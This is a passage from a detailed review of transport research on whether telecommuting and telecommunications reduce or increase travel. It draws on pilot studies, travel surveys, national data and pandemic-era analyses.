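Telecommuters free space on existing roads rather than adding lanes. Duranton and Turner reason that if driving expands to fill the available space, other drivers will replace anyone who leaves the road. They tested this with buses, which also take drivers off the road, and found no evidence that more buses reduced interstate traffic. To separate cause from effect, they used each area's Democratic vote in the 1972 presidential election, because areas that voted Democratic tended to expand public transport in the 1970s. They acknowledged that this method was weaker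 than using the old maps, and they did not test telecommuting.

In the example, the commuter who cuts their driving from 100 miles a week to 60 frees 40 miles of road space. If other people fill all of it, total driving doesn't fall, although the telecommuter has more free time and the new drivers make trips they value. Filling all of it requires a lot of latent demand, meaning trips that people want to make but don't because they currently take too long or cost too much. There may be plenty of latent demand around a crowded urban motorway. On an empty country road, congestion wasn't deterring anyone, so total driving falls by the full 40 miles.

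Other research casts doubt on a single one-for-one rule:

- Amedi (2026), in *Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?*, used Israeli administrative records and found that the effect of road capacity varies and is larger in more urban regions. It came mostly from young families on low to middle incomes who bought a second car. A family seems more likely to do that because of a new motorway than because some neighbours work at home on Fridays, so the space that telecommuters leave may fill more slowly than new lanes do.
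- Strong Towns' *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* describes a study of cities with and without tolls. In cities with no tolls, 1% more highway capacity led to nearly 2% more travel. In cities where all highways had tolls, it led to only 0.3% more.
- *"Downs's Law" under the lens of theory* objects that Duranton and Turner measured congestion by the amount of traffic per length of road, whereas economists usually measure it by delay. In its analysis, wider roads reduce delay and also increase the distance people travel.
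- Mokhtarian and her colleagues found no evidence of induced demand in a study of their own, although she acknowledged that this went against the mainstream.

Before 2011, most estimates for whole areas found that driving rose 0.3 to 0.7 percent for each 1 percent increase in road space, according to Duranton and Turner. There is good evidence that new road space attracts drivers, but the evidence that driving rises one-for-one is strongest for American interstates. Researchers still rely largely on studies of roads and buses to infer how fully other drivers fill the space that telecommuters leave.

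### When telecommunications do replace travel

*Beyond Telecommuting* recounts that in 1990 Salomon still saw very little evidence that telecommunications replaced transport. By 2009 there was more evidence, and Mokhtarian gives four reasons to expect some replacement.

Telecommunications sometimes does replace what came before. The telegraph put the Pony Express out of business, electronic bills have reduced post, and telecommuting seems to cut travel slightly overall. Replacement may also be larger than it appears in net figures, because added trips can offset it.

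Technology also takes up time that people might have spent going out. A small study that followed 18- to 23-year-olds found that those who used more technology at home spent less time on activities and trips elsewhere. Another study found a similar pattern by comparing people at a single point in time, but the reason may be that less sociable people spend more time online and less time out. A larger study that followed people over time found that the internet's early negative effects on social life faded.

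Better information can make shared transport more attractive. People who know when the next bus will come, or who can find a lift, have less need to drive. This replaces driving with other travel, so it can reduce traffic even if people make as many journeys as before.

The most important reason is that people replace more travel when it becomes expensive, difficult or dangerous. Telecommuting and teleconferencing have increased during floods, blizzards, transport strikes and terrorist attacks, and when petrol prices rose sharply. But the increase does not always last. A study found that many people were still telecommuting several months after the 1989 San Francisco Bay Area earthquake. After the 1994 earthquake in Los Angeles, however, a study of the whole area found little effect on telecommuting even at first, and travel returned to its earlier pattern within months. Yet a federal report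 on the 1994 earthquake found that 90% of 1,300 people who had received a special telecommuting package from their telephone company were still working at home that August. The report did not make clear whether they were skipping the commute or doing overtime.

A lasting rise in the price of travel, unlike an emergency, would give people a permanent reason to look for substitutes. But for most of the period Mokhtarian examined, telecommunications were competing with travel that was getting cheaper. Downs calculates that the real cost of driving a mile in the United States fell by 54% between 1980 and 2000. Mokhtarian thought a permanent rise in petrol prices might lead to a completely different outcome, though she strongly suspected that people would resist travelling less.

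Raising the price of driving would also help keep vacated roads clear. Downs exempts tolls and fuel taxes from triple convergence because a charge that persuades one driver to work at home also discourages others from taking the space. Without a charge, other drivers mostly fill the space a telecommuter leaves on a crowded road.

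## Pilot projects and household surveys

From the late 1980s, researchers could check how telecommuters travelled. Several public employers in the United States let some staff work at home for part of the week and asked them to record every trip in a diary. The diaries showed large reductions in travel. Researchers later used household surveys with thousands of participants, and often found that telecommuters travelled further than other workers.

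### California's state employees

California's state government ran the first large American pilot whose data outsiders could analyse. Officials became interested in telecommuting in 1984 as a way to save office space, and the pilot began in July 1987. *Telecommuting as a Transportation Planning Measure* (Kitamura, Nilles and colleagues, 1990) describes how the state chose participants from among volunteers. Nilles's consulting firm, JALA Associates, gave questionnaires to 1,039 potential telecommuters and 413 supervisors to find people with suitable tasks, personalities and managers. Supervisors then picked the telecommuters, using the firm's recommendations. The pilot started with 230 telecommuters and a control group of 192 volunteers who had similar jobs and kept commuting.

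Participants and the members of their households who were old enough to drive kept a three-day travel diary in the first half of 1988, when everyone still commuted, and another about a year later. In *Impact of Telecommuting on Spatial and Temporal Patterns of Household Travel*, Pendyala, Goulias and Kitamura (1992) analysed the diaries of the 219 people who returned usable ones both times, about half of those who had done so in 1988. They first looked for missing trips. For example, one person recorded a drive to the shops on the first day and then a drive from home to the shops on the third, so the researchers added the trip home.

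The table shows the results for the 73 telecommuters and 65 members of the control group.

| Average per person per day | Telecommuters in 1988 | Telecommuters in 1989, days at home | Telecommuters in 1989, days at the office | Control group in 1988 | Control group in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 3.99 | 1.94 | 4.00 | 4.30 | 3.95 |
| Trips to work | 1.02 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
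| Trips in the morning peak | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Miles travelled | 53.7 | 13.2 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.1 |

On days they worked at home, telecommuters made two fewer trips than before and travelled about 40 fewer miles, or 75% less. Their travel on office days hardly changed, so they did not make up the lost travel then. The control group's travel didn't change significantly either, so the reduction probably wasn't caused by something that affected everyone, such as petrol prices.

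The control group recorded 8% fewer trips in 1989, and Pendyala and colleagues suspected that some people had tired of filling in diaries. The group recorded no trips on 12 of its 195 diary days, up from 4 the year before. If the telecommuters had left out trips at the same rate, their true average would have been 2.09 trips on a day at home, not the recorded 1.94, which barely affects the result.

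Under-reporting is a bigger problem for the rest of the household. People who lived with telecommuters recorded 23% fewer trips once the telecommuting began. Kitamura and colleagues thought whole households might have started to plan their travel better, but warned that the diaries might be incomplete. Pendyala and colleagues considered it very likely that household members had left trips out. The diaries are therefore weak evidence that families travelled less, but they contain no evidence that families travelled more.

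### New errands, closer to home

The pilot also let researchers test whether telecommuters use their free time to go out more. Kitamura and colleagues found almost no change, with 1.57 non-work trips a day before and 1.51 after. Another count shows a fall from 2.97 a day in 1988 to 1.85 on days at home, but most of that fall comes from journeys home from work, which Kitamura and colleagues seem to have left out.

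*The Travel and Emissions Impacts of Telecommuting for the State of California* (Koenig, Henderson and Mokhtarian, 1996), a later analysis of the same pilot, covers only trips by car. On days at home, telecommuters made half a trip more for non-commuting purposes than they had before, but drove 5.3 fewer miles on such trips. Critics were right to expect telecommuting to produce new trips, but these were too short to affect the miles saved much. Overall driving still fell by 77%.

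Maps of the diary trips help explain how people could make more trips and drive less. Pendyala and colleagues plotted each non-work destination relative to the traveller's home. After people began telecommuting, they went to places closer to home, even on days when they commuted. The researchers suggest that people who discover a convenient shop on a day at home may keep using it for the rest of the week. If so, telecommuting reduces some non-commute travel too.

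A fall of 75% on one day is a much smaller fall over a week. Olszewski and Mokhtarian (1994), in *Telecommuting Frequency and Impacts for the State of California Pilot Project Participants*, found that participants telecommuted about six days a month on average. Half of them did so one day a week. The daily averages in the table imply the following weekly totals:

| Days at home per week | Miles per five-day week | Saving compared with 1988 |
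|---|---|---|
| None (1988) | 269 | |
| One | 238 | 12% |
| Two | 195 | 27% |

These totals leave out weekends, so the percentage saving over a full week would be smaller unless telecommuters also travelled less on Saturdays and Sundays.

### The Puget Sound pilot

In 1990 and 1991 the Washington State Energy Office ran a similar pilot around Puget Sound, the region that includes Seattle. According to *Telecommuting*, an article in the journal *Home Energy*, the pilot had 280 participants from 25 organisations. Some worked at home and others at a centre near their homes. Fewer people kept travel diaries. *Impacts of Center-Based Telecommuting on Travel and Emissions* (Henderson and Mokhtarian, 1996) uses diaries from 104 telecommuters and a comparison group of 41 people, most of whom had similar jobs in the same organisations.

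*Travel Diary-Based Emissions Analysis of Telecommuting for the Puget Sound Demonstration Project* also found large savings. Telecommuters made 30% fewer trips and drove 63% fewer miles on a telecommuting day. They also started a cold engine 44% less often, which matters for air quality because a cold engine produces much of a trip's pollution in its first minutes. In the diaries that Henderson and Mokhtarian studied, people who worked at home still drove on 57% of their days at home, compared with 82% of other working days.

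Henderson and Mokhtarian were most interested in people who used the centre. These telecommuters drove 63 miles on an ordinary working day and 29 on a day at the centre. They made about as many trips as usual, since they still had to drive to work and back, but the trips were shorter. This was the first such analysis of a centre, and it covered only eight people and 13 days at the centre.

With so few people, one person's habits can affect the results. One participant had a six-mile drive to the centre, instead of seven miles to the usual office. On the single day this person recorded at the centre, they went home for lunch and drove 24 miles in total. On days at the usual office, they averaged 15.5 miles, including one day when they also went home for lunch. The lunch trip on the centre day turned a small saving into an increase, and the researchers could not tell how often the person went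 home for lunch.

The results of the two pilots are close, considering that different agencies ran them in different states. Similarly, *Telecommuting and Travel* (Mokhtarian, 1991), a review of the evidence, reported that several independent studies, including one in the Netherlands, had found no increase in non-commuting trips. The pilots give strong evidence that participants travelled less on the days they telecommuted.

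### What the pilots left out

Participants saved more miles than most workers could expect to, because their trips were longer. Before they began telecommuting, participants in the California pilot averaged 13.0 miles per trip, compared with 5.7 miles statewide. In the Puget Sound pilot, telecommuters' commutes were twice as long as the regional average, so someone with an average commute could save only about half as many miles by staying home.

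This may have happened because people with long commutes were keener to volunteer. Organisers may also have favoured them, since Mokhtarian notes that commute length could be a criterion for choosing participants. A control group of similar volunteers helps show that telecommuting caused the participants' savings, but it doesn't show how much other workers would save.

Henderson and Mokhtarian left out weekend trips and trips by other household members because too few people had recorded them reliably. Their results would therefore not include a drive to a shopping centre by someone else in the household using the car a telecommuter had left at home, or a long errand the telecommuter had put off until Saturday.

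The pilots were also too short to show the full effect of house moves. Mokhtarian reports that, over the two years of California's data collection, 3% of telecommuters moved, or considered moving, at least 45 miles further from work. Of everyone who moved or considered it, 29% said being able to telecommute had played a significant or decisive part.

A few such moves can cancel many small savings. Someone who moves 45 miles further from work and still commutes four days a week travels an extra 360 miles a week, so three such people in every hundred telecommuters would add 1,080 miles a week. Based on figures from the California pilot, the other 97 would save about 3,000 miles by staying at home one day a week. The moves would use up a little over a third of that saving. This estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic for the first two years, because some of the 3% had only considered moving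 and others would have moved anyway. Mokhtarian concluded that other people's savings more than made up for the moves, but thought the moves might have a larger effect in the long term.

A pilot that follows a fixed group of people also cannot detect newcomers, who caused total travel to rise at the videoconference Mokhtarian studied in 1988. If a conference with several local sites cuts the average participant's journey by 30%, total travel still rises when attendance grows by more than 43%. A researcher who tracked only the people who would have come anyway would find a 30% saving.

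Commuting is less subject to this effect than conferences are, because employers do not usually hire more people when some of their staff work at home. But telecommuting may let someone accept a job that would otherwise be too far away. That person's occasional long commute is new travel, which a travel diary kept before the pilot could not include.

### Did telecommuting lengthen commutes?

Some agencies in the California pilot kept their telecommuting programmes going, so researchers could study a longer period. *The Impact of Telecommuting on the Commute Time, Distance, and Speed* (Ory and Mokhtarian, 2005) used a survey of 218 employees at six agencies, of whom 97 had telecommuted at some point and 121 never had. In late 1998, these employees filled in two timelines of the previous ten years. On one, they marked the periods when they had telecommuted at least two days a month. On the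 other, three pages away, they marked each change of home or job and the length of the commute that followed.

For each quarter, Ory and Mokhtarian calculated how far each person commuted on an average working day. They doubled the one-way distance and reduced the result by the share of working days spent telecommuting. For example, someone who lives 20 miles from work and telecommutes one day in five commutes an average of 32 miles a day.

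| Group | Miles commuted per working day | Minutes commuted per working day |
|---|---|---|
| People who never telecommuted | 31.0 | 58.4 |
| People who telecommuted at some point, over the whole decade | 31.8 | 55.8 |
| The same people, in periods when they telecommuted | 28.6 | 45.3 |
| The same people, in periods when they did not | 33.6 | 61.6 |

Whether telecommuting saved any travel depends on why telecommuters lived further from work. People who telecommuted at some point commuted 2.6% further over the decade than people who never did. If telecommuting led them to live further away, this comparison is fair, and telecommuting slightly increased commuting. But if they would have lived that far away anyway, we should compare the periods when they telecommuted with the periods when they did not. By that comparison, telecommuting cut their commuting by 15%.

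Ory and Mokhtarian tried to settle this in a companion paper by checking whether people moved before or after they began to telecommute, and by asking how much telecommuting had influenced each move. They found more evidence that people moved away for other reasons and then telecommuted to cope with the distance than that telecommuting led them to move. If so, telecommuting attracted people who already had long commutes and reduced their travel.

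About three-quarters of the telecommuters commuted less in the periods when they telecommuted, and the rest commuted more. A minority with very long commutes pulled up the average for telecommuters. The median telecommuter commuted 24.0 miles a day over the decade, compared with 26.4 miles for the median person who never telecommuted.

This is better evidence about moves than any of the pilots provided, but it has weaknesses. The participants all worked for one state government and had to remember commutes from up to ten years earlier. Those who were already telecommuting in 1988 may have had unusual reasons for doing so. Ory and Mokhtarian also counted only commuting, so their 15% saving doesn't account for extra errands.

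### The survey of England

National travel surveys avoid some of these problems because they cover people who never volunteered for a telecommuting project and record errands as well as commutes. Researchers at the University of Sussex, led by Bernardo Caldarola, used the English National Travel Survey to study about 269,000 people and 3.6 million trips between 2005 and 2019. They compared people who worked at home with those who did not, allowing for differences in income, age, region and other characteristics.

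*New research casts doubt on environmental benefits of hybrid working* (Vowles, 2022) reports that people who worked at home once or twice a week made 14.9% fewer commuting trips than people who went in every day. They still travelled eight miles further each week, because they lived 7.6 miles further from their workplaces. People who worked at home three or more days a week lived 4.2 miles further away than daily commuters, but stayed at home often enough to travel 14.7 miles less.

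The first group was about four times as large as the second. Most remote workers therefore travelled further than other commuters, though they made fewer trips. The difference averaged about three and a half miles a week across both groups.

Remote workers also made about 8% more non-work trips. Those who only occasionally worked at home covered nine more miles a week on such trips than other workers did. Households with at least one remote worker travelled 22 miles (15.9%) further a week than households with none. Public transport accounted for 8.6 of those extra miles and cars for 8.4, so the effect on road traffic was much smaller than the effect on total travel.

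Caldarola cautioned that the study had not shown that remote work caused any of this. Remote workers may differ from other people in ways the survey does not record. For example, a consultant who works at home between visits to clients will appear as a remote worker who travels a lot. If the firm banned working at home, the consultant would probably travel even more.

### Why pilots and surveys disagree

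Pilot studies and household surveys can both be accurate and still seem to contradict each other, because they make different comparisons. Suppose one worker lives 25 miles from the office and works at home on Fridays, while a colleague lives 10 miles away and commutes every day.

| | Calculation | Miles per week |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommuter, before telecommuting | 5 × 50 | 250 |
| Telecommuter, with Fridays at home | 4 × 50 | 200 |
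| Colleague who commutes every day | 5 × 20 | 100 |

A researcher running a pilot compares the first two rows and finds that telecommuting saves 50 miles a week, which is substitution. A researcher using a survey compares the last two rows and finds that the telecommuter travels twice as far as the colleague. This looks like complementarity, though nobody in the example has made an extra trip.

Survey researchers can try to remove this difference by comparing people who live equally far from work, but that leaves out the effect of any moves that telecommuting caused. If they don't hold distance constant, they attribute all of telecommuters' long commutes to telecommuting, including those that began before it. A survey that records one week of travel doesn't show whether the long commute or the telecommuting came first.

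Pilots and surveys also disagree for reasons other than selection. Surveys include more kinds of travel than most pilots did, and people in a survey may have had years to change their habits or move house. Many of them telecommute less regularly than people in an organised programme. Pilots would miss real complementarity that takes years to develop or that affects other members of the household.

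To find out how much of the extra travel telecommuting causes, researchers need something that affects whether people telecommute but doesn't otherwise affect how far they travel. Duranton and Turner used old maps of explorers' routes and railways for this purpose in their research on roads, but an equivalent for telecommuting is hard to find. A fast home internet connection, for instance, makes telecommuting easier, but it also makes online shopping easier and may be more common in some kinds of neighbourhood than others.

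### How study design changes the result

Reviews of the research suggest that broader studies find smaller savings. The State Smart Transportation Initiative's *Remote work could increase driving and transportation emissions* (2022) cites a 2020 synthesis of 39 studies on remote work and the environment. Many of the studies reported benefits, but the more rigorous ones, which also covered factors such as non-work travel and home energy use, generally found smaller benefits. The Initiative also describes a more recent analysis in which telecommuters' work trips fell significantly but their other trips rose by more, in both number and distance.

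Widening a study's scope can reduce the measured saving only if the added categories contain extra travel or energy use. The smaller savings in broader studies are therefore evidence that telecommuters offset some, though not necessarily all, of what they save. Even a study that includes every trip a household makes can wrongly assume that a long commute began after telecommuting when it began before.

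Link's *Telecommuting most likely increases travel* summarises a 2024 review that focuses on cause and effect and reports mixed findings. Many studies found benefits because people made fewer work trips, but these studies often did not count the total distance people travelled. Studies that tried to identify causes tended to find that telecommuting increased total travel and encouraged urban sprawl.

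This is the most serious challenge to Ory and Mokhtarian's conclusion. If surveys found more travel only because people with long commutes chose to telecommute, the extra travel should disappear when studies correct for that choice. According to the review, it usually doesn't. However, Link gives no figures for the size of the increase, and each study is only as reliable as its method of separating the effects of telecommuting from the reasons people chose it. Ory and Mokhtarian had direct information about the order of events, but their sample included only 97 people who had telecommuted, all in one workforce between 1988 and 1998. Both results could be right if telecommuting has had more influence on where people live since 1998.

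### One day a week or five

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all telecommuters as one group. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not all teleworkers reduce travel*, grouped them by how many days a week they worked remotely. They used travel surveys from the Puget Sound region, where Washington State had run its pilot more than 30 years earlier. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each worker's amount of driving from characteristics such as income, neighbourhood and days of remote work, then estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

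People who worked remotely one day a week drove more than similar people who never did, both before and after the pandemic. Those who worked remotely two days a week drove about the same amount or slightly more. Only people who worked remotely three to five days a week drove less. In 2023, those with three remote days drove about 10 fewer miles per working week than people who were always on site, and those with five remote days drove about 19 fewer.

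These savings are much smaller than those in the early pilots. Telecommuters in the California pilot travelled 40 fewer miles on a day at home, more than twice the reduction Ling and colleagues found for a full week of remote work. This is probably partly because the pilots attracted people with long commutes. Ling and colleagues found that the savings came mainly from frequent remote workers who lived far from work, while results for people with short commutes were mixed.

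The 2026 results are correlations, so they do not show that a single remote day causes people to drive more. People whose jobs allow one day at home may drive more for other reasons. But the English survey found the same pattern, with more travel among people who worked at home once or twice a week and less among those who did so three or more times. Two surveys in different countries, analysed with different methods, are unlikely to both show this pattern by chance.

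Some evidence suggests that part-time remote work saves travel elsewhere. *Evaluating the effect of post-pandemic hybrid work on travel behaviour* (2026) uses a 2023 survey of workers in Greater Kuala Lumpur. Hybrid workers, who divide the week between home and the workplace, made more stops per outing and went out fewer times a day. A statistical model predicted that workers who switched to hybrid work would drive 4.8% fewer miles per outing. This suggests that telecommuters can combine errands into fewer trips, but it does not show how much they would drive in a week.

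If the number of days matters this much, the overall effect depends on how many people telecommute only occasionally. In the English survey, people who worked at home three or more days a week made up about a fifth of remote workers. If each group's average stayed the same, that share would have to exceed about 35% for remote workers as a whole to commute less far than other people. Counting their extra non-work trips would raise that threshold.

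There is good evidence that telecommuting replaces the commute on days people work from home, and reasonably good evidence that people who telecommute for most of the week travel less in total. A government would have little reason to expect one day a week at home to reduce traffic much. It is still unclear how much of the extra travel among occasional telecommuters is due to telecommuting, because researchers who looked at the order of events reached different answers from those who used other causal methods. None of these surveys or pilots measured how many other drivers took the road space that telecommuters freed.

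## National data on telecommunications and travel

Traffic counts include every driver, so national totals of vehicle miles already include driving due to errands, house moves and people using the road space that telecommuters free up. Aggregate studies use totals like these, usually one figure a year for a whole country or industry, instead of records of individuals. They can show only the net effect, not how much travel was replaced and how much was added.

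The totals also depend on incomes, prices and population, so researchers have to estimate how much people would have driven without telecommuting before they can measure its effect. A 1% error in that estimate can be larger than the effect.

### Telecommuting and total driving

Choo, Mokhtarian and Salomon (2005), in *Does telecommuting reduce vehicle-miles traveled?*, made what they believed was the first estimate of this kind. They had data on American driving from 1966 to 1999 but on the number of telecommuters only from 1988 to 1998, so they worked in two stages. They first used the longer period to predict driving from factors other than telecommuting, then checked whether the errors in those predictions varied with the number of telecommuters.

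For the first stage they tried 15 measures of economic activity, transport prices, road space and population. Their preferred model used five: GDP per person, the price of petrol, fuel efficiency, and price indices for all consumer goods and for transport. These explained about 65% of the variation in the yearly change in driving per person.

Choo and colleagues used yearly changes because driving, incomes and most of the other measures rose throughout the period, and any two rising series look closely related. Differencing, or subtracting each year's figure from the next, removes most of this shared trend. Income then helps to explain driving only if driving grew unusually fast in the years when income did. Without differencing, the researchers could explain more than 90% of the variation, but much of that came from the trend.

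In the second stage, driving fell further below the prediction when there were more telecommuters. If telecommuting had no effect, chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about 6% of the time, just above the 5% cutoff most researchers use.

| Estimate for 1998 | Change in US driving |
|---|---|
| Best estimate from the statistical model | −2.1% |
| 90% confidence interval | −3.9% to −0.3% |
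| 95% confidence interval | −4.3% to +0.1% |
| Separate calculation from commute lengths | −0.8% |

Choo and colleagues did not believe their best estimate, which was that telecommuting cut driving by 2.1%. That would mean telecommuting saved more driving than all public transport in the United States, which they estimated saved about 1.8%. It would also mean that each day at home saved 66 miles of driving if people telecommuted once a week, or 44 miles if they did so one and a half days a week. Participants in early pilots saved only about 33 miles per day at home, even though they had long commutes.

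They therefore made a separate calculation, multiplying 15.7 million telecommuters by 60 days a year and a 27-mile round trip, then taking 76% of the result to allow for commuters who did not drive alone. This came to 19.3 billion miles, or 0.8% of national driving. They considered it a reasonable upper limit because it left out new errands, house moves and other drivers.

The finding that telecommuting cut driving by "0.8% or less" thus rests on the same kind of arithmetic as the federal forecast of 1993. The statistical model adds evidence that there was any net reduction after other drivers had responded.

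That evidence is fragile, mainly because it relies on only 11 yearly figures for telecommuters. The figures came from telephone surveys of 2,000 to 2,500 households, and they rose 41% in one year, from 11.1 million in 1997 to 15.7 million in 1998. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.6 million people working at home in 1997, although it included only employees with formal arrangements. Choo and colleagues thought their own figures were probably too high.

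They also chose not to convert the telecommuting figures to year-to-year changes, because that would have left 10 observations instead of 11. They used the logarithm of each year's total, which still rose over the decade. Anything else that rose over those years and slowed the growth of driving could therefore produce the same result.

The estimate also depended on the first-stage model of driving per person. Across five such models, it ranged from 2.1% to 3.3%, and the model that fitted best gave the lowest figure. Choo and colleagues warned that a better model might weaken the estimate further. None of their preferred models showed an effect of road space on driving, although Duranton and Turner later found a large one by comparing cities. National figures may be too coarse to show some real effects.

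One problem could make the saving look smaller than it was. People may telecommute because traffic is heavy, so years with a lot of driving may also have more telecommuters, which would hide some of the reduction. All eight models that Choo and colleagues reported pointed to a reduction, and the one they preferred had the weakest evidence for it. A small net saving is most likely, but the data cannot rule out zero.

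### Telephone calls and travel as a whole

Choo's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *Aggregate Relationships Between Telecommunications and Travel*, covered many uses of telecommunications besides telecommuting, using American data from 1950 to 2000. Over those years, driving grew from 418 billion to 2,534 billion miles a year, and domestic air travel grew from 8 billion to 515 billion passenger miles. Local telephone calls grew from 65 billion a year to a peak of 554 billion. Public transport was the exception, losing almost half of its passengers.

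It is hard to tell from such figures whether calls lead to travel or travel leads to calls. A sales representative may telephone a client to arrange a visit, then telephone again after the visit to settle the details. Choo dealt with this by using structural equation modelling, which estimates several equations together. One equation models the effect of calls on travel, and another models the reverse. Others cover prices, the supply of roads and telephone lines, the growth of suburbs, and the economy.

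To separate the effect of travel on calls from the effect of calls on travel, the method requires a variable that directly affects only one of them. In Choo's models, for example, the cost of travel directly affects travel but not calls. If people also make fewer calls when travel becomes more expensive, the model attributes the drop in calls to the drop in travel.

Choo first paired particular kinds of telecommunications, such as local calls or mobile phones, with particular kinds of travel, such as driving or flying. This gave 28 possible effects, counting each direction separately:

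| Result | Number of effects |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | 17 |
| Substitution | 2 |
| No significant net effect | 9 |

Both cases of substitution involved mobile phone subscribers and public transport passengers. Choo's explanation was that passengers tended to have low incomes, and mobile phones were very expensive until the mid-1990s. If so, the negative relationship had little to do with calls replacing trips. The 17 cases of complementarity do not amount to 17 separate confirmations, because they all come from the same country over the same half-century.

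Choo then combined driving, public transport and flying into one index of travel, and local and long-distance calls into another of telephone use. Each increased the other, but travel had the larger effect. When travel grew faster than usual by one standard deviation (a measure of how much growth typically varies from year to year), calls grew faster by 0.36 of a standard deviation. The corresponding effect of calls on travel was 0.24. Travel had the larger effect in six of the seven versions of the model. This is plausible because most trips involve a call or two, but most calls do not lead to a trip.

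In *Telecommunications and travel demand and supply* (2006), Choo and Mokhtarian reported complementarity for telephone calls and passenger driving alone, with more of either leading to more of the other. The results for mobile phones were less clear. Choo found that more travel led to more subscribers, but that more subscribers did not lead to more travel. A mobile phone can prompt a meeting at short notice, but it can also save someone a wasted journey, and Choo suspected that these effects cancelled out. The number of subscribers is also a poor measure of how much people use their phones.

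These results are compatible with telecommuting having slightly reduced travel. Under the assumptions behind the 0.8% estimate, telecommuters worked from home about 0.9 billion times in 1998, while Americans made hundreds of billions of telephone calls a year. A call to a supplier or a friend can accompany or prompt a trip, even if a day of telecommuting replaces one. The reduction from telecommuting was also small compared with the growth in driving.

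### Money spent and miles travelled

Economists who studied spending instead of trips and calls reached conflicting results. Selvanathan and Selvanathan (1994) estimated how consumer purchases of private transport, public transport and communications responded to incomes and prices in the United Kingdom and Australia from 1960 to 1986. In both countries, all three were substitutes for one another, so when one became more expensive, people bought more of the other two.

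Plaut (1997), in *Transportation-communications relationships in industry*, found that communications and transport were complements for businesses in the European Community. Industries that bought a lot of communications services also tended to buy a lot of transport. Choo notes that industry accounts for about two-thirds of spending on the two services, so complementarity in industry could outweigh substitution among consumers.

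But Plaut compared different industries at a single point in time, which is weak evidence about what happens when one industry starts to communicate more. A wholesaler takes orders by telephone and sends out lorries, while a hairdresser does little of either. The wholesaler would spend more than the hairdresser on both communications and transport even if every telephone call saved it a journey.

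Spending can also move differently from use when prices change. Suppose that the price of a call falls from 50 cents to 20 cents, while driving still costs 20 cents a mile:

| | Before | After | Change in use | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 100 calls for $50 | 200 calls for $40 | +100% | −20% |
| Driving | 1,000 miles for $200 | 1,100 miles for $220 | +10% | +10% |

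In this example, calls and miles both increase, which looks like complementarity, but spending shifts from calls to driving, which looks like substitution. Real prices have fallen further than in the example. In Choo's data, the average monthly mobile phone bill fell from $341 to $40 after adjusting for inflation, while the number of subscribers rose to 109 million.

This cannot fully explain the British and Australian result, because Selvanathan and Selvanathan accounted for prices. Their method, the Rotterdam demand system, also separates the effect of a price from the effect of having more money to spend. If cheaper calls leave a household with an extra $30 and it spends the money on a train trip, the method attributes the trip to higher real income. Choo's data on calls and travel include the trip regardless of the reason. Calls and trips can therefore be substitutes in the economist's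 sense even if cheaper calls lead people to travel more.

The place and period may matter too. Choo thought that the same method might show complementarity in the United States. Researchers later applied a similar method to American household spending from 1984 to 2002 and found that cheaper communications mostly went with more travel. More expensive travel led people to buy more communications in slightly more cases than it led them to buy less.

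### Could rising incomes explain both?

The most important objection to these findings of complementarity is that telecommunications and travel may have grown together because Americans became richer, without either causing the other. Between 1950 and 2000, the US economy grew more than fivefold after inflation, and driving grew sixfold. People with more money buy more cars and make more long-distance calls, and businesses in a busy economy make more deliveries and take more telephone orders.

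Choo's models partly address this. They use yearly growth rates, which removes most of the shared trend, and they control for GDP, unemployment and the share of women in the labour force. The relationship between calls and travel remains after these adjustments, so rising national income is unlikely to fully explain it.

However, the evidence is weaker for the effect of calls on travel, which is the direction that matters most for traffic. When Choo estimated each equation separately, the effect of travel on calls was statistically significant, but the effect of calls on travel was too small to distinguish from chance. The latter became larger when Choo estimated the equations together, but that result depends on the assumptions used to separate the two directions. One assumption is that household size directly affects calls but not travel. If people in smaller households also drive more,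 the model will wrongly attribute some of their driving to telephone calls.

The combined model also has eight equations, estimated from only 49 years of data. It scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on three common measures of fit, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually look for at least 0.9. GDP is also an incomplete control. Two years with the same economic growth can differ in how much firms trade with distant customers, which affects both calls and business trips.

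Controlling for income removes a rival explanation for the growth in travel, but it can also hide part of the effect of telecommunications. If the telephone helps firms find customers, and the economy grows as a result, people earn more and travel more. A model that holds income constant does not count this extra travel as an effect of telecommunications.

The national data are good evidence that telecommunications did not cause a large fall in total travel before 2000. More telephone calls did not significantly reduce travel in any of Choo's models. The evidence that calls increased travel is moderate, and the size of any increase is uncertain.

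Differencing helps researchers avoid mistaking a shared trend for cause and effect, but it also removes much of the evidence about slow changes, a problem that better controls would not solve. If cheap telephone calls let firms and families spread out over 30 years, the extra driving in any one year is small and need not follow that year's growth in calls. National totals include this driving, but a model of yearly changes will mostly miss it.

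## The pandemic as a test: commuting, driving, public transport and business trips

Before 2020, researchers could barely detect telecommuting in national traffic figures, and most of the people they studied had chosen to telecommute. In March 2020, American employers sent office staff home within weeks, whether or not they wanted to go. Speroni and Taylor (2023) report in *The Future of Working Away from Work and Daily Travel* that Americans worked 62% of paid days at home in May 2020, about 37% by the end of that year, and 31% in 2022. Before the pandemic, the figure was about 5%.

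The year 2020 is a better test of substitution than the early pilots, because people with short commutes stayed at home too. The shift was still not random, because some jobs, such as driving a bus, can't be done at home. GAO estimates that between 2019 and 2021 telework grew by 25 percentage points among the best-paid quarter of workers and by 6 points among the worst-paid quarter.

Changes other than remote work also affected travel during the pandemic. Closures reduced driving, while some passengers switched from buses and trains to cars because they feared infection. People who lost their jobs stopped commuting and had less money to spend on other trips. Most of these changes had faded by 2023, but much of the remote work remained.

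### One per cent fewer people on site

In *Impacts of remote work on vehicle miles traveled and transit ridership in the USA* (2024), Zheng, Wang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of remote work on travel. They combined Google location data and a monthly survey of working arrangements with federal figures on driving and public transport. Their data cover 48 states, Washington DC and 217 metropolitan areas from April 2020 to October 2022. According to MIT's *The Impact of Remote Work on how People Travel in the US*, they found that a 1% fall in the number of people working on site reduced driving by about 1% and public transport trips by 2.3%.

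The researchers compared how places changed over time. If remote work rises more in one state than in another, and driving also falls more there, remote work may be a cause. A change that affects every state equally, such as a national recession, cannot explain the difference, but local differences can. For example, a state with a lot of remote work may also have kept its restaurants closed for longer or had more cautious residents.

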